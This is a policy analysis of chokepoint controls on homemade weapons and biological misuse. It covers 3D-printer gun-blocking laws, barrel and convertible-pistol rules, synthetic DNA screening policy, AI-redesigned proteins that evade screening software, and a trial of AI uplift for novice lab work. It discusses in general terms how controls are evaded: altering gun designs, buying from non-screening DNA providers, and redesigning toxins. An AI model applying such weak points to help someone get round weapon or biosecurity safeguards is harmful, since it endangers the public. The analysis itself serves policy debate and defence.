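California's AB 2047 was much stricter in June 2026 than when it became law in September. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2026), the June version required the state's Department of Justice to publish detailed performance standards by September 2028. Manufacturers would have had to certify each printer model, the department would have listed the certified models, and selling any other model would have been illegal from December 2029. Sellers would have faced civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and disabling the software to make guns would have been a misdemeanor.

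The California Department of Justice told legislators that its share of the work needed technological expertise "outside DOJ's existing scope and capabilities", according to a fiscal analysis by the California Legislature. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2026) found no existing performance standards for this kind of software and doubted that the department could judge a standard written by somebody else.

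In August the Senate changed the bill so that the department would set requirements only after ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards for materials and products, had published a standard for blocking technology. The final text, which CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, became law on September 26. By July 1, 2027, the department must start checking every three months for an ASTM standard. If ASTM has published one that demonstrates that blocking is technologically feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum requirements. The sales ban begins one year after that. If ASTM has published no standard by July 1, 2029, the department may stop checking.

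ASTM's standard would start the process, but the department may add to the standard or depart from it. Staff had heard that ASTM would publish the standard a few months before September 2028. If so, the department would have until about mid-2030 to write its requirements, and the ban might not begin until 2031.

Stevenson (2026), writing for the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never issue a standard and the law is "effectively neutered". His prediction about ASTM seems too confident, because the information given to Senate staff suggests that it is already working on something. But he may be right that the law will have no practical effect. ASTM could publish a method for testing blocking software without showing that any software passes, and the department might then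 conclude that feasibility remained unproven.

His earlier Fabbaloo article, *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), speculated that senators knew the idea would not work and wanted someone else to take the blame for ending it. A kinder explanation is that the department had admitted it could not write the standard.

The August changes widened the law in one respect by removing the June version's exemption for printers sold only to certain industries, such as aerospace and biomedical companies. The final text isn't limited to consumer printers, although Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) describes the measure as focused on future sales of them. The only fixed exemption for machines covers printers used exclusively to make entertainment props, but the department may create others.

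| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers only |
| What the software must block | Firearms, unfinished frames and receivers, major components, conversion parts | Firearms, including frames and receivers, and conversion devices |
| Who acts first | State working group | ASTM International |
| Who writes the binding standard | Division of Criminal Justice Services | Department of Justice |
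| What would stop the ban | A finding that blocking is not feasible | No ASTM standard by July 1, 2029, or none that shows feasibility |
| Likely start | Mid-2029 or later | About 2031 if ASTM publishes in mid-2028 |
| Penalties | Court orders, private suits, $5,000 per product for gun businesses | None specified |
| Exempt | Buyers with both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license, if the attorney general approves | Printers used only for props |

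The Senate removed the $25,000 penalty and the misdemeanor. The final text still makes it "unlawful" to sell a printer without approved blocking technology, but specifies no consequence for doing so. State lawyers could probably still sue under California's general unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

Neither state requires people to give up or modify a printer they already own. *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that existing machines would be exempt. That is right for owners who keep their machines, but it may not hold for those who resell them. The June version of California's bill exempted private sales of older printers, but the final version bans any sale or "transfer for consideration" of a printer that lacks the technology. New York's ban also has no exception for used machines. Read literally,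 both laws will eventually forbid a hobbyist to sell an old printer to a neighbor, although regulators in either state might decide otherwise.

### How a printer could recognize a gun part

3D printing starts with a file that describes an object's shape. A program called a slicer divides the shape into thin horizontal layers and converts them into instructions for the printer, such as where to move and how much plastic to release. The printer's built-in software, or firmware, carries out the instructions. Detection software could check the design at any of these stages.

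The simplest check would block exact copies of known gun files, but a trivial change to a file would defeat it, so supporters want software that compares shapes. Lieb (2026), an Associated Press report on the New York law, described software that analyzes a design's dimensions and structural features, compares them with a library of gun parts and rejects designs that are too similar. A Dartmouth engineering professor likened it to a phone app that identifies flowers from a photograph. Someone has to decide how similar a design must be to be rejected. Requiring less similarity catches more altered gun parts but also blocks more harmless parts, such as brackets.

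The choice of where to run the check matters nearly as much.

A check in the printer's firmware would apply to every print job, whichever program prepared the file. But the firmware receives a long list of movements, so it would have to reconstruct the shape from them, and a cheap printer has little computing power to spare for that. Owners can also replace the firmware on many printers.

Detection is easier in the slicer, which runs on an ordinary computer and has the whole shape to work with. The printer must then reject instructions from any other slicer, or an owner could use one without the check. That would end the use of independent and open-source slicers on those machines, unless the printer could verify that another program had done the check. California's June version mentioned such a "handshake" as an option.

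A cloud service could compare each design with a large library and add new gun files the day they appeared. But owners would have to upload every design, including confidential prototypes and medical devices, and a printer without an internet connection could not be used. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the California Senate Committee on Public Safety that the cloud is the only feasible option, because printers cannot do the comparison themselves. That claim may be too strong, since a slicer on a home computer could probably hold a compressed library, but someone would still have to keep the library up to date.

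Benchtop DNA synthesizers pose the same difficulty, because the person the check is meant to restrain has the machine it runs on.

### A worked example of the errors

Suppose people send a million designs to printers with blocking software, and 100 of the designs are gun parts. The software catches 95 percent of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the other designs. These figures are invented, but the error rates would be respectable for software that has to recognize altered designs.

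The software blocks 95 gun parts and lets 5 through. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless designs, or 0.5 percent, so fewer than 2 percent of the designs it blocks are gun parts.

This happens because gun parts are so rare, and slightly better software would not change it much. For half of the blocked designs to be gun parts, the software would have to wrongly block only about one in 10,500 harmless designs while still catching 95 of the 100 gun parts. If gun parts were ten times as common and the error rates stayed at their original levels, about 16 percent of blocked designs would be gun parts.

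The harm from 5,000 false alarms would depend on whether owners could get a blocked design reviewed. A false alarm is a nuisance if a person reviews the design and answers within the hour, but without a review, a small business may be unable to make its product. Neither statute provides for an appeal, though the regulators could add one. The statutes also don't require companies to report blocked prints to the police. If they did, at these rates more than 98 percent of the reports would concern innocent people.

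The 95 percent figure also applies only if each person tries once. Someone whose design is refused can change it and try again, and they learn from the refusal that the last version was too close to something in the library. If every new version had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of success. In practice, people learn from failures and share what works, so the attempts would not be independent. A company could limit the number of attempts, but only by tracking what each customer tries to print.

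California's June version partly addressed this by requiring the standards to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error and recognizing that no program would catch everything. The Senate removed those provisions along with the other details, so the software's accuracy now depends on ASTM and the department.

### Is print blocking worth having?

Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that harmless pipes can look like gun parts, and an S-shaped wall hook can look like a part that makes a semiautomatic gun fire automatically. Stevenson similarly objects that the difference between a harmless object and a gun part lies in what a person means to do with it, which cannot be determined from its shape. A program that permits toy drills will also permit a gun frame that somebody has made to look like a toy drill.

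Opponents also expect the software to miss a lot. The coalition in California argued that people with little skill could alter a design until the software no longer recognizes it, or print innocent-looking pieces and then reshape and join them. People can also avoid the software by building a printer from common components or, as the California Rifle and Pistol Association pointed out, by buying one in another state.

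Some in the industry support the laws but share the critics' doubts that they will work. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association backs the legislation in both states but that "it's not going to work". He called it "more of a political statement than anything else".

Companies that sell detection software are more optimistic. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops shape-matching technology, told Lieb that geometric search is "mature" and "ready to be applied to this problem". Geometric search is already used commercially, for example to find duplicate parts in a manufacturer's catalog. But success there is weak evidence that it would work against users who want to fool it, because people who design catalog parts aren't trying to hide them from the search.

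Since determined people will keep finding copies of gun files, Everytown concludes that the most effective step is to stop the printing itself. Everytown told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the technology to do this already exists, and listed recent cases in the state. Police found an 18-year-old in San Jose with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom. Earlier, police in Santa Rosa arrested a 14-year-old for making a ghost gun with a printer.

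These cases are the best argument for the laws. A 14-year-old with a printer from an ordinary store may not know how to replace its firmware, and may give up after a few blocked prints. The other cases on Everytown's list support its argument less well. One man arrested with a printed assault rifle had previously pleaded guilty to making guns for a trafficker. Someone in that business has a reason to keep an old printer running, buy one in Nevada or pay for a design that passes the check. Blocking software would probably stop some curious teenagers and impulsive beginners but do little about organized production. Nobody has measured how many printed crime guns come from each group.

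The number of printers already in use limits what either law can do soon. According to Decker, the world had about 30,000 in 2012 and has more than 3 million now. Every printer sold before the bans begin can print guns for as long as it works.

New printers are easier to control because a few companies sell many of them. In June 2026, 20 local prosecutors asked Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to add blocking technology voluntarily (Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies*, 2026). If the largest manufacturers agreed, their new printers would include the technology in every state, even those that never pass a law requiring it. This concentration worries EFF because a company allowed to accept designs only from its own software can also use that power to shut out competitors and collect data on what its customers make.

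The laws may also face constitutional challenges. The California Senate Judiciary Committee was unsure whether requiring a company to install particular software would count as compelled speech. It saw much less risk under the Second Amendment because the bill regulates the commercial sale of machines, not guns. The Fifth Circuit later held in *Deare*, decided in November, that the amendment covers the sale of firearms. That decision does not bind courts in California or New York, and a machine that mostly makes toys and brackets is very different from a firearm. The rules that apply to files would be easier to challenge.

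### Barrels and other parts that are hard to print

A barrel has to contain the pressure of every shot, and printed plastic does this badly. Most people who print a frame for a modern pistol therefore buy a factory-made metal barrel, which federal law lets them order by mail without a background check.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 704 in October 2025. From July 1, 2027, anyone who wants a barrel that is not attached to a gun will generally have to get it in person through a licensed dealer, who must run a background check and record the transaction. The state already required gun businesses to give certain notices and verify the buyer's age before selling such a barrel.

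For printed guns, the barrel is a better chokepoint than the frame. Every conventional gun needs a barrel, and making a good one at home takes more work than printing a frame. Barrel rules would also apply mostly to existing gun and parts businesses, which are much easier to supervise than everyone who owns a printer.

Regulating barrels burdens many lawful buyers. Barrels wear out, and target shooters replace them to improve accuracy or to use different ammunition. These buyers will have to visit a dealer for a part they used to order by mail. Existing barrels are also plentiful, and California has no authority over a Nevada store that sells one to a visitor for cash.

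Federal law generally bars importing barrels for guns that could not themselves be imported. In May 2026, ATF proposed easing the restrictions on barrel imports. The proposal would not affect California's rules for retail sales, but it could increase the supply of barrels in states without such rules.

The European Union has regulated barrels for years. Its firearms directive lists "essential components": the barrel, the frame, the receiver (both halves, if there are two), the slide, the cylinder, and the bolt or breechblock. A separate component belongs to the same legal category as the gun it is made for, so a person who needs a permit to buy a certain pistol also needs one to buy its barrel or slide. The directive also requires manufacturers to mark components they sell separately.

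The EU's longer list of regulated parts removes much of the advantage of printing a frame. An American who prints one can buy the rest of the pistol online, while a European has to show a permit to buy the barrel and slide from a lawful dealer. The longer list also makes the exact definition of a frame less important. If an EU company sold parts that fell just short of the legal definition, its customers would still need several other regulated parts.

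### A gun designed around the European list

The FGC-9 is the best-known attempt to avoid these controls. "FGC" stands for an obscene dismissal of gun control, and "9" for the gun's 9-millimeter ammunition. A designer living in Germany released the files in 2020 for people in countries where they could not buy regulated parts. Builders combine printed pieces with ordinary hardware that gun laws do not cover, and make the barrel themselves. Opponents of the military government in Myanmar have used the gun in combat, and police in several European countries have found finished or partly built examples.

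The FGC-9 shows that no list of regulated gun parts, however long, can make homemade guns impossible. Regulators could add more items, but they would soon be licensing ordinary hardware-store goods that nearly all customers buy for innocent purposes. Everytown warns in *Printing Violence* that new printable designs threaten the laws that have kept European gun violence below American levels.

That warning is reasonable, but the gun is weaker evidence against the European rules than it seems. Its designers had to solve a problem that an American with a printed frame can avoid by ordering a few parts. Each builder still needs more skill and has to do more work, with more chances to fail or attract attention. Many people who would assemble a mail-order kit in an afternoon would not take on such a project. For those who would, the rules on barrels and slides still make building a gun harder,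 although published instructions reduce the difficulty over time.

It also suggests that if SB 704 makes barrels hard to get, some Californians might look at designs that need no factory-made barrel. Most will probably find it simpler to buy a barrel in another state. EU residents have fewer such opportunities because the directive applies in every member country.

### Pistols that accept conversion devices

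Barrel rules don't address conversion devices, which people attach to working guns. Possessing one without authorization is already a serious federal crime, but the devices are tiny, cheap to print and easy to mail. California has therefore turned to regulating the pistols that accept them.

AB 1127, which Newsom also signed in October 2025, bars licensed dealers from selling "semiautomatic machinegun-convertible pistols" from July 1, 2026, with exceptions that include sales to police. These are pistols that have a particular internal trigger part and that someone can fit with a converter by hand or with common household tools, without further machining. The definition doesn't name a brand, but it covers most Glocks and pistols that copy their design. Dealers who break the rule risk fines at first and can eventually lose their licenses. People who already own such pistols may keep them.

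The test resembles the federal phrase "readily be converted", but it is much easier to apply than ATF's eight factors, because a California dealer mostly needs to know whether a pistol has the specified part. A manufacturer can also see exactly what it would have to change to sell its pistols lawfully, and a legislature that wants safer designs may see that as an advantage. The danger, as with unfinished receivers, is that a company could make the smallest change that takes its pistol outside the definition. Somebody could then design a converter for the new version.

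New York followed in the budget bill that contained its printer law. NRA-ILA's *New York* (2026) reported that the bill bans "convertible pistols" and described them as commonly owned handguns. Everytown's *NEW YORK SHUTS DOWN THE 'PLASTIC PIPELINE'* (2026) called New York the second state to pass comprehensive legislation against homemade machine guns.

Gun-rights groups, including the National Rifle Association and the Second Amendment Foundation, challenged AB 1127 in federal court within days of its signing, in *Jaymes v. Bonta*. Their Second Amendment argument is stronger than any against the printer laws. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the government may not ban handguns, which it described as Americans' most common choice for self-defense, and Glocks are among the country's most popular handguns. California can answer that dealers still sell many other pistols. It can also argue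 that the law targets how easily a gun can be converted into a machine gun, which governments may restrict. The plaintiffs reply that attaching the converter is already a crime, and that the state is taking a lawful product from everyone because some people commit that crime.

Later in October 2025, Glock said it would discontinue many of its models, and it introduced a "V" series with internal changes that gun dealers and journalists understood as an attempt to make conversion harder. Glock said it was simplifying its product range and did not credit the law. The company probably began the work before Newsom signed the bill, since it is unlikely to have redesigned its main products in a few weeks. Chicago, New Jersey and Minnesota had already sued Glock over how easily people could convert its pistols, which gave it another reason to redesign them.

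Whatever the motive, a single manufacturer's decision can change the new pistols on sale in every state, including those that would never pass a law like AB 1127. No regulator could get the same result by pursuing everyone who can print a converter. But millions of older Glocks will remain in use for decades, and existing converters fit them. California buyers may also have to wait for the new design, because the state's dealers can generally sell only handgun models on an official roster, and a redesigned pistol is not added automatically.

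## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who uses AI to plan a biological attack is roughly like someone who has a gun file but no printer. An open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, might supply the plan, but the person still needs biological material. Companies that make DNA to order are one possible source. The most commonly proposed control on biological misuse of AI is therefore to have these companies check what each customer has ordered and who the customer is.

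DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long chains built from four kinds of units called nucleotides. The order of the units, or sequence, carries the genetic instructions. A customer can send a sequence to a company, known as a provider, which builds the chain and ships it. Biologists constantly use this service for work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests, but it can also produce part of a pathogen. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the purchase adequately.

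AI has made an old worry about the misuse of synthetic DNA more urgent. The 2024 federal screening framework came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the White House science office's announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024). In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws that require screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026), a notice from a think tank that helped organize the letter. AI companies have their own reason to like mandatory screening, since another industry would have to catch some of the misuse of their products. But leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA signed the letter too.

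### What happens to an order

Before making the DNA, the provider runs the customer's sequence through software that compares it with a database of sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so good software also compares the proteins that the sequences encode. Providers may write their own software, buy it or use a free program. *Closing the implementation gap* mentions one free program, the open-source Common Mechanism from the biosecurity organization IBBIS.

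The software checks an order piece by piece, because a long, harmless sequence could contain a short hazardous one. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide, says the software had to examine every stretch of 200 nucleotides under the 2024 framework. The newest US policy covers orders of 50 nucleotides or more. Three nucleotides encode one building block of a protein, so 200 nucleotides encode about 66 and 50 encode only 16. A stretch that short is more likely to look the same in a dangerous organism and its harmless relatives. Lowering the minimum catches more hazards but tends to produce more false alarms.

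When the software finds a match, someone trained in biology has to decide what it means. The sequence may belong to a gene that many harmless bacteria share, or the customer may be developing a vaccine against the pathogen the sequence came from. The 2024 framework let providers set aside "exempted sequences", which match a listed agent but pose no known risk of disease or poisoning. As with software that looks for gun parts, nearly all alarms will concern innocent people, but a DNA provider at least has a specialist to review them.

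The provider also needs to verify that the customer and their institution are real and, if the order contains a sequence of concern, that they have a legitimate use for it. This is harder than a gun dealer's background check, because the provider has to judge whether a stranger's research sounds plausible, and a small new company may have little to show except a website and a business registration.

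If the provider is satisfied, it makes the DNA. Otherwise it can refuse the order and report it. It also keeps records of the order and the screening, for at least eight years under the new US policy. After a suspicious outbreak, investigators could search those records for customers who ordered related sequences, much as police use dealers' records to trace a gun. But DNA has no serial number, so investigators would have to start from the sequence.

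### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

Private companies began screening before the government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how screening software appeared in the mid-2000s and gene-synthesis companies formed consortia to share or develop it. In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first government guidance, which recommended that providers check their customers and compare orders with official lists of dangerous agents.

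*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies the HHS guidance as the first of its kind issued by any country. The guidance was voluntary, but it was meant to help providers comply with existing federal rules on who could have certain pathogens and toxins and what companies could export. HHS revised it in 2023 because the original had focused on the complete genomes of listed agents and technology had since advanced.

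Under the 2024 framework, institutions that received federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that met its screening standards. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages of screening. From April 26, 2025, providers would check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against lists of regulated agents, and verify that any customer whose order matched had a legitimate purpose. From October 13, 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, look for harmful sequences from organisms not on the lists, and try to detect hazards spread over several short sequences.

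Providers mostly attested to their own compliance. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), a company could comply by posting a statement on its website that it followed the framework, or by giving the statement to its customer and the funding agency.

On May 5, 2025, nine days after the planned start of the first stage, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States. The government missed the deadline by 15 months. ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, stated on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* only that a revision or replacement was coming. The date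 for the stricter second stage passed three weeks before the replacement appeared.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. It replaces the 2024 framework and will take full effect in October 2027. From then on, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from an "Adherent Supplier". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a briefing for research institutions, explains that HHS will keep a public list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.

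The main improvement is that suppliers must now send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, instead of vouching for themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screeners and suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and report concerns they cannot resolve, while screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

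The penalties fall mostly on the buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a researcher who violates the policy can immediately lose their funding and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The government can use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people it pays, so universities have a strong reason to control how their laboratories order DNA.

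These duties still bind only people who take federal research money and suppliers who want to sell to them. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals have no duty to choose a supplier that screens. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require that. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do.

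This is a serious weakness because someone planning an attack is unlikely to worry about losing a federal grant. The policy can protect the public from such a person only indirectly, by leading suppliers to screen customers it does not cover. Under the White House text, agencies should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so, and the policy does less than the 2025 order called for.

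*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, includes reactions from US specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but objected that it leaves sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, and that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch.

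Gronvall's last point describes a limit on every version of this control. A gun needs a frame of some kind, but a dangerous pathogen doesn't have to be made from synthetic DNA, because pathogens also exist in nature and in laboratory collections. Screening protects best against people whose only realistic option is to order the DNA, such as anyone seeking a virus no longer found in nature, like smallpox, which is officially held in only two laboratories.

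### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only Congress can extend the duty to every US supplier. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to do so, S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would give the Department of Commerce a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the equipment to make it, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to screen orders and verify customers whether or not a buyer had federal funding. Inspectors would audit sellers and test them at random intervals. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

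S. 3741 would also create a shared system to detect hazardous orders that customers split among several companies. The system would have to protect customers' privacy. A drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is working on. To limit delays, providers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record and skip customer checks for plainly harmless products.

The bill covers companies that sell to people in the United States, including foreign companies, although US courts may struggle to collect penalties from them. It appears to leave out US companies that sell only abroad. NTI wants the final law to cover sales to foreign customers as well.

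A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, has been before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since August 31, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI has asked the sponsors to combine it with S. 3741. In July, House leaders listed a narrower bill for the floor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), which concerns NIST's standards. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

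States can act through their own institutions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* warns suppliers that California may impose additional requirements on purchases by the University of California and California State University systems.

The European Union could have a binding screening rule for its whole market before the United States does. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that includes screening of synthetic DNA. ARI (2026), a US group that campaigns for AI safeguards, described the act as must-pass legislation. As a regulation, the act would apply directly in every member country once the European Parliament and national governments adopted it. As with the EU's common list of gun components, a common rule matters because a customer refused by a French provider could otherwise try a company in another member country.

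The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024 that asked providers to screen orders and customers, and asked researchers to buy from providers that do. It did not create a legal duty for either group.

| Measure | Status | Who has a duty to act |
|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Voluntary | Nobody |
| US framework, 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 | Nobody now |
| US national policy, November 2026 | Binding in stages until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that sell to them |
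| S. 3741 | Pending in the Senate | Everyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesizers to people in the US, if it passes |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed | Suppliers across the EU, if it passes |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody |

### Why screening 80 percent of the market can stop very few people

The biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030, more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers will recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Reaching the 80 percent target would be a considerable achievement, but it would not mean stopping 80 percent of attackers.

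Suppose ten companies of equal size sell DNA. Eight screen perfectly, and two do not screen at all. A hundred people each want a sequence that the eight would refuse.

Suppose 100 people try to order dangerous DNA from ten companies of equal size, eight of which screen orders. If each person chooses a company at random and gives up when it refuses, screening stops 80 of them. If each is willing to try up to three companies, it stops only about 47. If they all know which two companies don't screen, it stops nobody. The result depends on how much the buyers know and how persistent they are, even though 80 percent of the market screens in every case. Illicit gun buyers could likewise turn to sellers that didn't run background checks when only some sellers of parts kits ran them.

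The example leaves out the risk a buyer takes by trying again after a refusal. If companies report refused orders to the FBI and a buyer needs three attempts, an agent may visit the buyer before the third. Reporting can therefore matter more than refusal while some companies still don't screen, but it doesn't stop a buyer who goes straight to one of those companies.

Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave a would-be attacker unsure which providers might let an order through. The public list of Adherent Suppliers works against that aim. A company missing from the list may still screen carefully, but its absence suggests that it might not. Universities need to know where they may buy, and a list sent to thousands of purchasing offices would probably not stay private. Requiring every supplier to screen would greatly reduce the problem.

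A stated policy also does not ensure that a provider screens orders properly. Researchers who tested compliance found that providers sometimes filled orders they should have stopped.

### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Screening software that looks for similarity has trouble detecting a hazard that doesn't resemble anything in its database. Drug developers use AI protein design tools to improve enzymes and antibodies. These tools can now propose a protein with a sequence quite different from a natural one that might still fold into much the same shape and do the same job. If someone applied such a tool to a toxin, screening software might not recognize the resulting sequence.

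In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs recognized the original proteins well but were unreliable on the redesigned ones, and some performed much worse than others. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's developers on updates. After the updates, the programs caught an average of about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

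About 3 percent of those variants still got through. It is difficult to say how dangerous that is, because the researchers used computer models to predict which variants would work and did not make any of them. Many redesigned proteins fail in practice, so a lot of the most worrying variants may be harmless, but an attacker would need only one that worked. The team also withheld some data and methods from the published paper, and IBBIS decides who may see them. This is a sensible precaution, because nobody could recall the information once it was published.

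Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reported follow-up tests of four updated programs on shorter fragments of redesigned proteins of concern. Two of the programs could reliably detect fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, exceeding the US framework's standard. New versions of the other two also did better. These results are good evidence that 50 nucleotides is a practical minimum for screening, even for AI-designed sequences.

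Horvitz nevertheless calls for new approaches to screening, because design tools will keep improving and could produce sequences even less like any known one. One approach would be to predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles. S. 3741 would have NIST research models that do this. They would be valuable but are hard to build, and a model that accurately predicted which new proteins are toxic would itself be dangerous to publish.

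NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for putting a hidden watermark into proteins as an AI tool generates them, without spoiling their function. A provider that found the watermark would know that an AI tool had designed the sequence. This could help when a company runs the design tool on its own servers. If the tool has open weights, a user can probably remove the watermarking step, so a provider couldn't infer from a missing watermark whether an AI tool had designed the sequence.

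### Synthesizers on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees an order unless the machine transmits it. The synthesizer is the counterpart of a 3D printer that makes gun frames at home.

The 2024 framework asked manufacturers of DNA synthesizers to report suspicious buyers and protect the machines against hacking. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs* adds that from October 2026, manufacturers were supposed to build in a check that runs before the machine makes any sequence. The new policy is stricter and requires machines bought by federally funded laboratories to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It allows limited offline use under conditions approved by NIST.

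New York's printer law follows nearly the same plan, but the DNA version is more likely to work. Anyone can buy a 3D printer for a few hundred dollars, whereas a synthesizer costs far more and mostly goes to professional laboratories, so its manufacturer can reasonably ask who the buyer is. The machine also uses up chemicals, and some models accept only the manufacturer's own supplies, which gives the company further chances to notice a customer who has dropped out of contact. Current machines generally make fairly short pieces of DNA, and joining them into a long sequence takes additional skill.

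The DNA industry also has screening software that providers have used for years, while the companies developing print-blocking software are mostly adapting tools from other uses. As with 3D printing, though, some companies will be reluctant to upload confidential designs.

Neither policy covers machines already in use, and Gronvall warned that many synthesizers in laboratories remain open to misuse. The White House encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require it. The used market could keep synthesizers that don't screen available for years, although laboratories eventually replace equipment and a complex instrument without maintenance may not last as long as a printer or a pistol. Private buyers also have no duty to choose a new machine that screens.

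### How much AI helps at the bench

Screening is most effective against people who have no other way to make or obtain the DNA. A refused order may end a beginner's project, but an expert may have alternatives. Screening would therefore be less effective against AI misuse if AI could give beginners those same alternatives.

Written tests suggest that AI models can provide a great deal of knowledge about virology. In April 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit SecureBio published a set of difficult questions about problems in virology experiments. Virologists answered about 22 percent of questions in their own specialties correctly, and OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of the set correctly. Better written answers may not make a novice good at laboratory work, much of which consists of steady technique and noticing when something looks wrong.

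The research group Active Site tested this directly in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over several weeks, the participants used safe substitutes to attempt five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material.

Only 5.2 percent of participants with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks. That is about four people against five, so the trial had almost no power to detect a difference in the final result. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, though no difference was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it (p = 0.059). The researchers estimated that AI made success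 on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The results are consistent with a modest benefit, and they rule out that a mid-2025 chatbot could make most beginners competent within weeks. They are weaker evidence about late 2026 because developers have since released much more capable models, which may be better at interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment or guiding someone through a procedure step by step. Only another trial with current models could show how much the benefit has changed.

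If models become good at teaching laboratory skills, more people will be able to use the DNA they order, which makes it more important that providers check orders. But some of those people will also learn enough to manage without a provider, and screening cannot stop them. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) place synthesis screening alongside controls on AI models and biological data, and devote most of their remaining chapters to detecting outbreaks, identifying who caused them and responding. Gronvall likewise wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pathogen came from mail-order DNA, a benchtop machine or an animal such as a bat.

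## Restricting precursor chemicals

A precursor is a chemical used to make another product, such as a drug, an explosive or a poison. Governments have restricted precursors for decades, even though anyone could read about their uses in textbooks and patents, and later on websites. These controls have a much longer record than the screening of DNA orders. Economists have also measured how one illegal market changed when it suddenly lost its main suppliers.

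### Treaty schedules and shop counters

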